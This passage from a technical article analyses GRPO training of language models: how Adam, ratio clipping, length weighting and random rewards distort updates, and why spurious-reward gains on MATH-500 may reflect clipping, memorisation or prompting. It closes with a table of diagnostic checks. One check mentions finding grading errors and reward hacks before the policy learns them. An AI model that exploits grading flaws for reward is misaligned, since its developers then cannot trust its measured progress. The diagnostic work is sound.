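| 100 | 0.45 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 3.2 |

Adam compresses rare, very large gradients, much as a squashing function compresses rewards, so differences in gradient size between batches shrink. It also cancels any constant factor that multiplies the gradients throughout a run. It preserves the relative weights of rollouts within a batch, because the code adds up their gradients before applying Adam. A rollout with ten times the advantage still counts ten times as much in that sum.

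Adam also weakens ratio clipping. Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, but Adam's momentum term, m, still contains earlier gradients and keeps moving the parameters in the same direction. Fontana and colleagues calculate that, with β₂ = 0.95 and no other gradients, the first step after clipping is 92% as large as the last step before it, and the fifth is about two-thirds as large. They suggest that future methods might drop ratio clipping, since GRPO also works with one update per batch, when clipping never activates. The paper derives these results but doesn't test them in training runs.

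Length weighting causes a further mismatch. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a short answer gets more weight. Suppose a correct answer of 100 tokens has an advantage of +1, a wrong one of 400 tokens has −1, and both open with the same sentence. With equal token weights, the two contributions to that sentence would cancel. Under GRPO's weighting, each of its tokens gets a net weight of 1/100 − 1/400, which is positive, so training reinforces the opening only because the correct answer was shorter.

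### What happens when rewards are random

If a coin toss decides every reward, all answers have the same expected reward and the average policy gradient is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested training methods this way, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a standard set of mathematics problems. Performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which don't clip ratios or divide by a standard deviation. It changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and harmed it with another. In a separate bandit test with two equally good actions, GRPO, unlike REINFORCE, drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start.

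The clipping formula suggests how this drift could arise. If other updates have raised a token's ratio above 1.2, rollouts with positive advantages no longer affect it, but those with negative advantages still lower its probability. Below 0.8, only rollouts with positive advantages still affect the token, and they raise its probability. An unlikely token can reach both limits. A token whose probability starts above 0.83 can reach only the lower one, because its probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping can only favour increases in its probability.

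Dividing by the standard deviation cannot cause an average drift on its own. When rewards are random, each rollout in a group is equally likely to get any of the group's advantages. These add up to zero, so each rollout's advantage averages zero with or without the division.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO and tested on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%. Random rewards raised this by 21.4 percentage points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct more often than the others. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%.

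When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably led to improvement, though individual runs without clipping could still improve or get worse by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but named clipping as the explanation in a revised abstract from 2026.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, copied the main settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. This is only limited evidence that clipping has little effect, because the unclipped part is random and largely cancels out over many updates. If the correction always pushed the same way, its accumulated effect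 could match that of the unclipped part after about 290 (17²) updates.

They did find that clipping made the model's answers less varied and prevented a failure. One Llama model trained without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then collapsed when its gradients exploded around step 150. This is a reason to be cautious about dropping clipping, as Fontana and colleagues suggest.

Another explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, compared a Qwen model before and after training with misleading rewards. On MATH-500, the model became more confident of the correct answers but worse at predicting the full text, which suggests it was recalling the answers. They traced the effect to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting specific neurons there. On a benchmark without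 leaked questions, the gain was marginal. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also tested random and inverted rewards, and found that only accurate rewards gave steady improvement on newly generated calculation problems.

Leaked questions cannot explain the newest results. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo-2, saved shortly before and shortly after its training data shifted towards high-quality and task-focused text. They trained both versions on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each combination:

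| Source of answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the result depends on what the model can already almost do. It also depends on the prompt. With nonsense questions, another OLMo-2 version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never passed 23% without it.

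The average gain across runs is much smaller than the gains in the best runs, which attract attention. The average can be positive without a biased update. A model that starts at 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so random changes to its parameters can raise average accuracy.

Some of the gain reported from a training run may be achievable without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reported improvements, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, rest on weak measurements of the starting model. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points, over two-thirds of the gain from training with random rewards.

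Clipping can favour common behaviour, but experiments give conflicting results on how much it contributed to these gains. They more consistently indicate that a rise in a Qwen model's test score is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

### A sequence of checks

You can't tell from the training loss which behaviours a run reinforces. Fontana and colleagues show that GRPO's advantages cancel in the loss at the first update on a batch, leaving only the KL penalty, however good or bad the policy is. The checks below are ordered from those that need only saved data to those that need extra training runs. Checks with no published source in the last column are suggestions based on the arithmetic in this and earlier sections.

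| Check | Fault it reveals | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Plot advantage against raw reward | A transform or the rest of the group hides differences in reward | Suggestion |
| Add up the update weight by reward quantile | Common, fairly good answers outweigh rare, excellent ones | Suggestion |
| Record which tokens hit the ratio limit | Clipping holds back unlikely tokens | Published: *DAPO*, *DLER*, Chen and colleagues |
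| Count groups with identical rewards and groups with one success | A few rollouts, or a few grading errors, control the update | Published for all-correct groups (*DAPO*); suggestion for single successes |
| Track pass@1 together with pass@k | The policy repeats familiar solutions and loses others | Published: Tajwar and colleagues, Plyusov and colleagues |
| Multiply all rewards by ten | The result depends on an arbitrary scale | Suggestion, based on a proof by Fontana and colleagues |
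| Train on random rewards | The score changes for reasons unrelated to the reward | Published: Oertell and colleagues, Shao and colleagues |
| Plant a rare outcome with a known reward | A large reward has no more effect than a small one | Suggestion |

For the first check, the code must save each reward before clipping or squashing it. A flat stretch at the top of the plot means high rewards have become indistinguishable. In the running example, B would appear at both +3.87 and −0.05, the two advantages GRPO gave it earlier. A spread like this at a single reward value comes from the other rollouts in the group.

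The second check adds up the advantages in each band of raw reward, after applying length weights and leaving out clipped tokens. In the example, C makes up the top 1% of rewards. Before length weights and clipping are applied, C gets 74% of the net upward push with mean-centring only, but 15% with GRPO in groups of 16. If prompts use different reward scales, ranking rewards within each prompt is better.

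Chen and colleagues report that usually fewer than 1% of tokens are clipped, so the clipped share alone is not very informative. Checking each clipped token's starting probability and whether its advantage was positive shows whether clipping is limiting the reinforcement of rare successes in particular.

At a pass rate of 1%, 93% of the groups of 16 that change the policy contain exactly one success, so their updates depend on a single successful rollout. Reading a sample of these successful rollouts is an easy way to find grading errors and reward hacks before the policy learns them.

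If pass@1 rises while pass@k falls, the model is becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve and losing its less common solutions. *Mirage or Method?* uses pass@k to measure how well a model suits a task before training, and finds that this fit determines whether odd results appear, such as gains from random rewards. Measuring pass@k before training therefore helps to interpret later results.

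The scaling check compares two runs with the same random seed, one of which has its rewards multiplied by a constant. Without a KL penalty, and with a negligible ε, their curves should match apart from rounding errors. A difference points to one of those two terms, a fixed reward clip, a squashing function or a cap on gradient size. The check is most useful with mean-centring only, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the constant before any later step. A useful variant is to multiply only one prompt's rewards by ten, which should change nothing under GRPO but give that prompt ten times the weight under mean-centring.

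The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with misleading rewards as a standard control. One run is not enough because the results vary so much with the seed. Running several seeds, with and without clipping, on a benchmark the model cannot have memorised would distinguish systematic drift from luck. Oertell and colleagues' two-action bandit is a good first test of the same training code because it needs much less compute. Neither test can detect the problems with standard-deviation normalisation described earlier, because those arise only when rewards differ systematically between answers.

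The last check tests the whole process at once. The developer picks a harmless phrase that the model produces in about 1% of answers and trains two disposable copies of the model. One copy gets a small bonus for the phrase, and the other gets a bonus 20 times larger. At each checkpoint, the developer computes the phrase's probability directly instead of estimating it from sampled answers. If the probability follows the same curve in both copies, some step between the reward and the update is discarding the size of the bonus.

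If neither curve moves, searching the rollouts will show whether the phrase ever appeared. With 256 rollouts per step, an outcome with 1% probability appears two or three times per step on average, but one with 0.01% probability appears about once every 39 steps.
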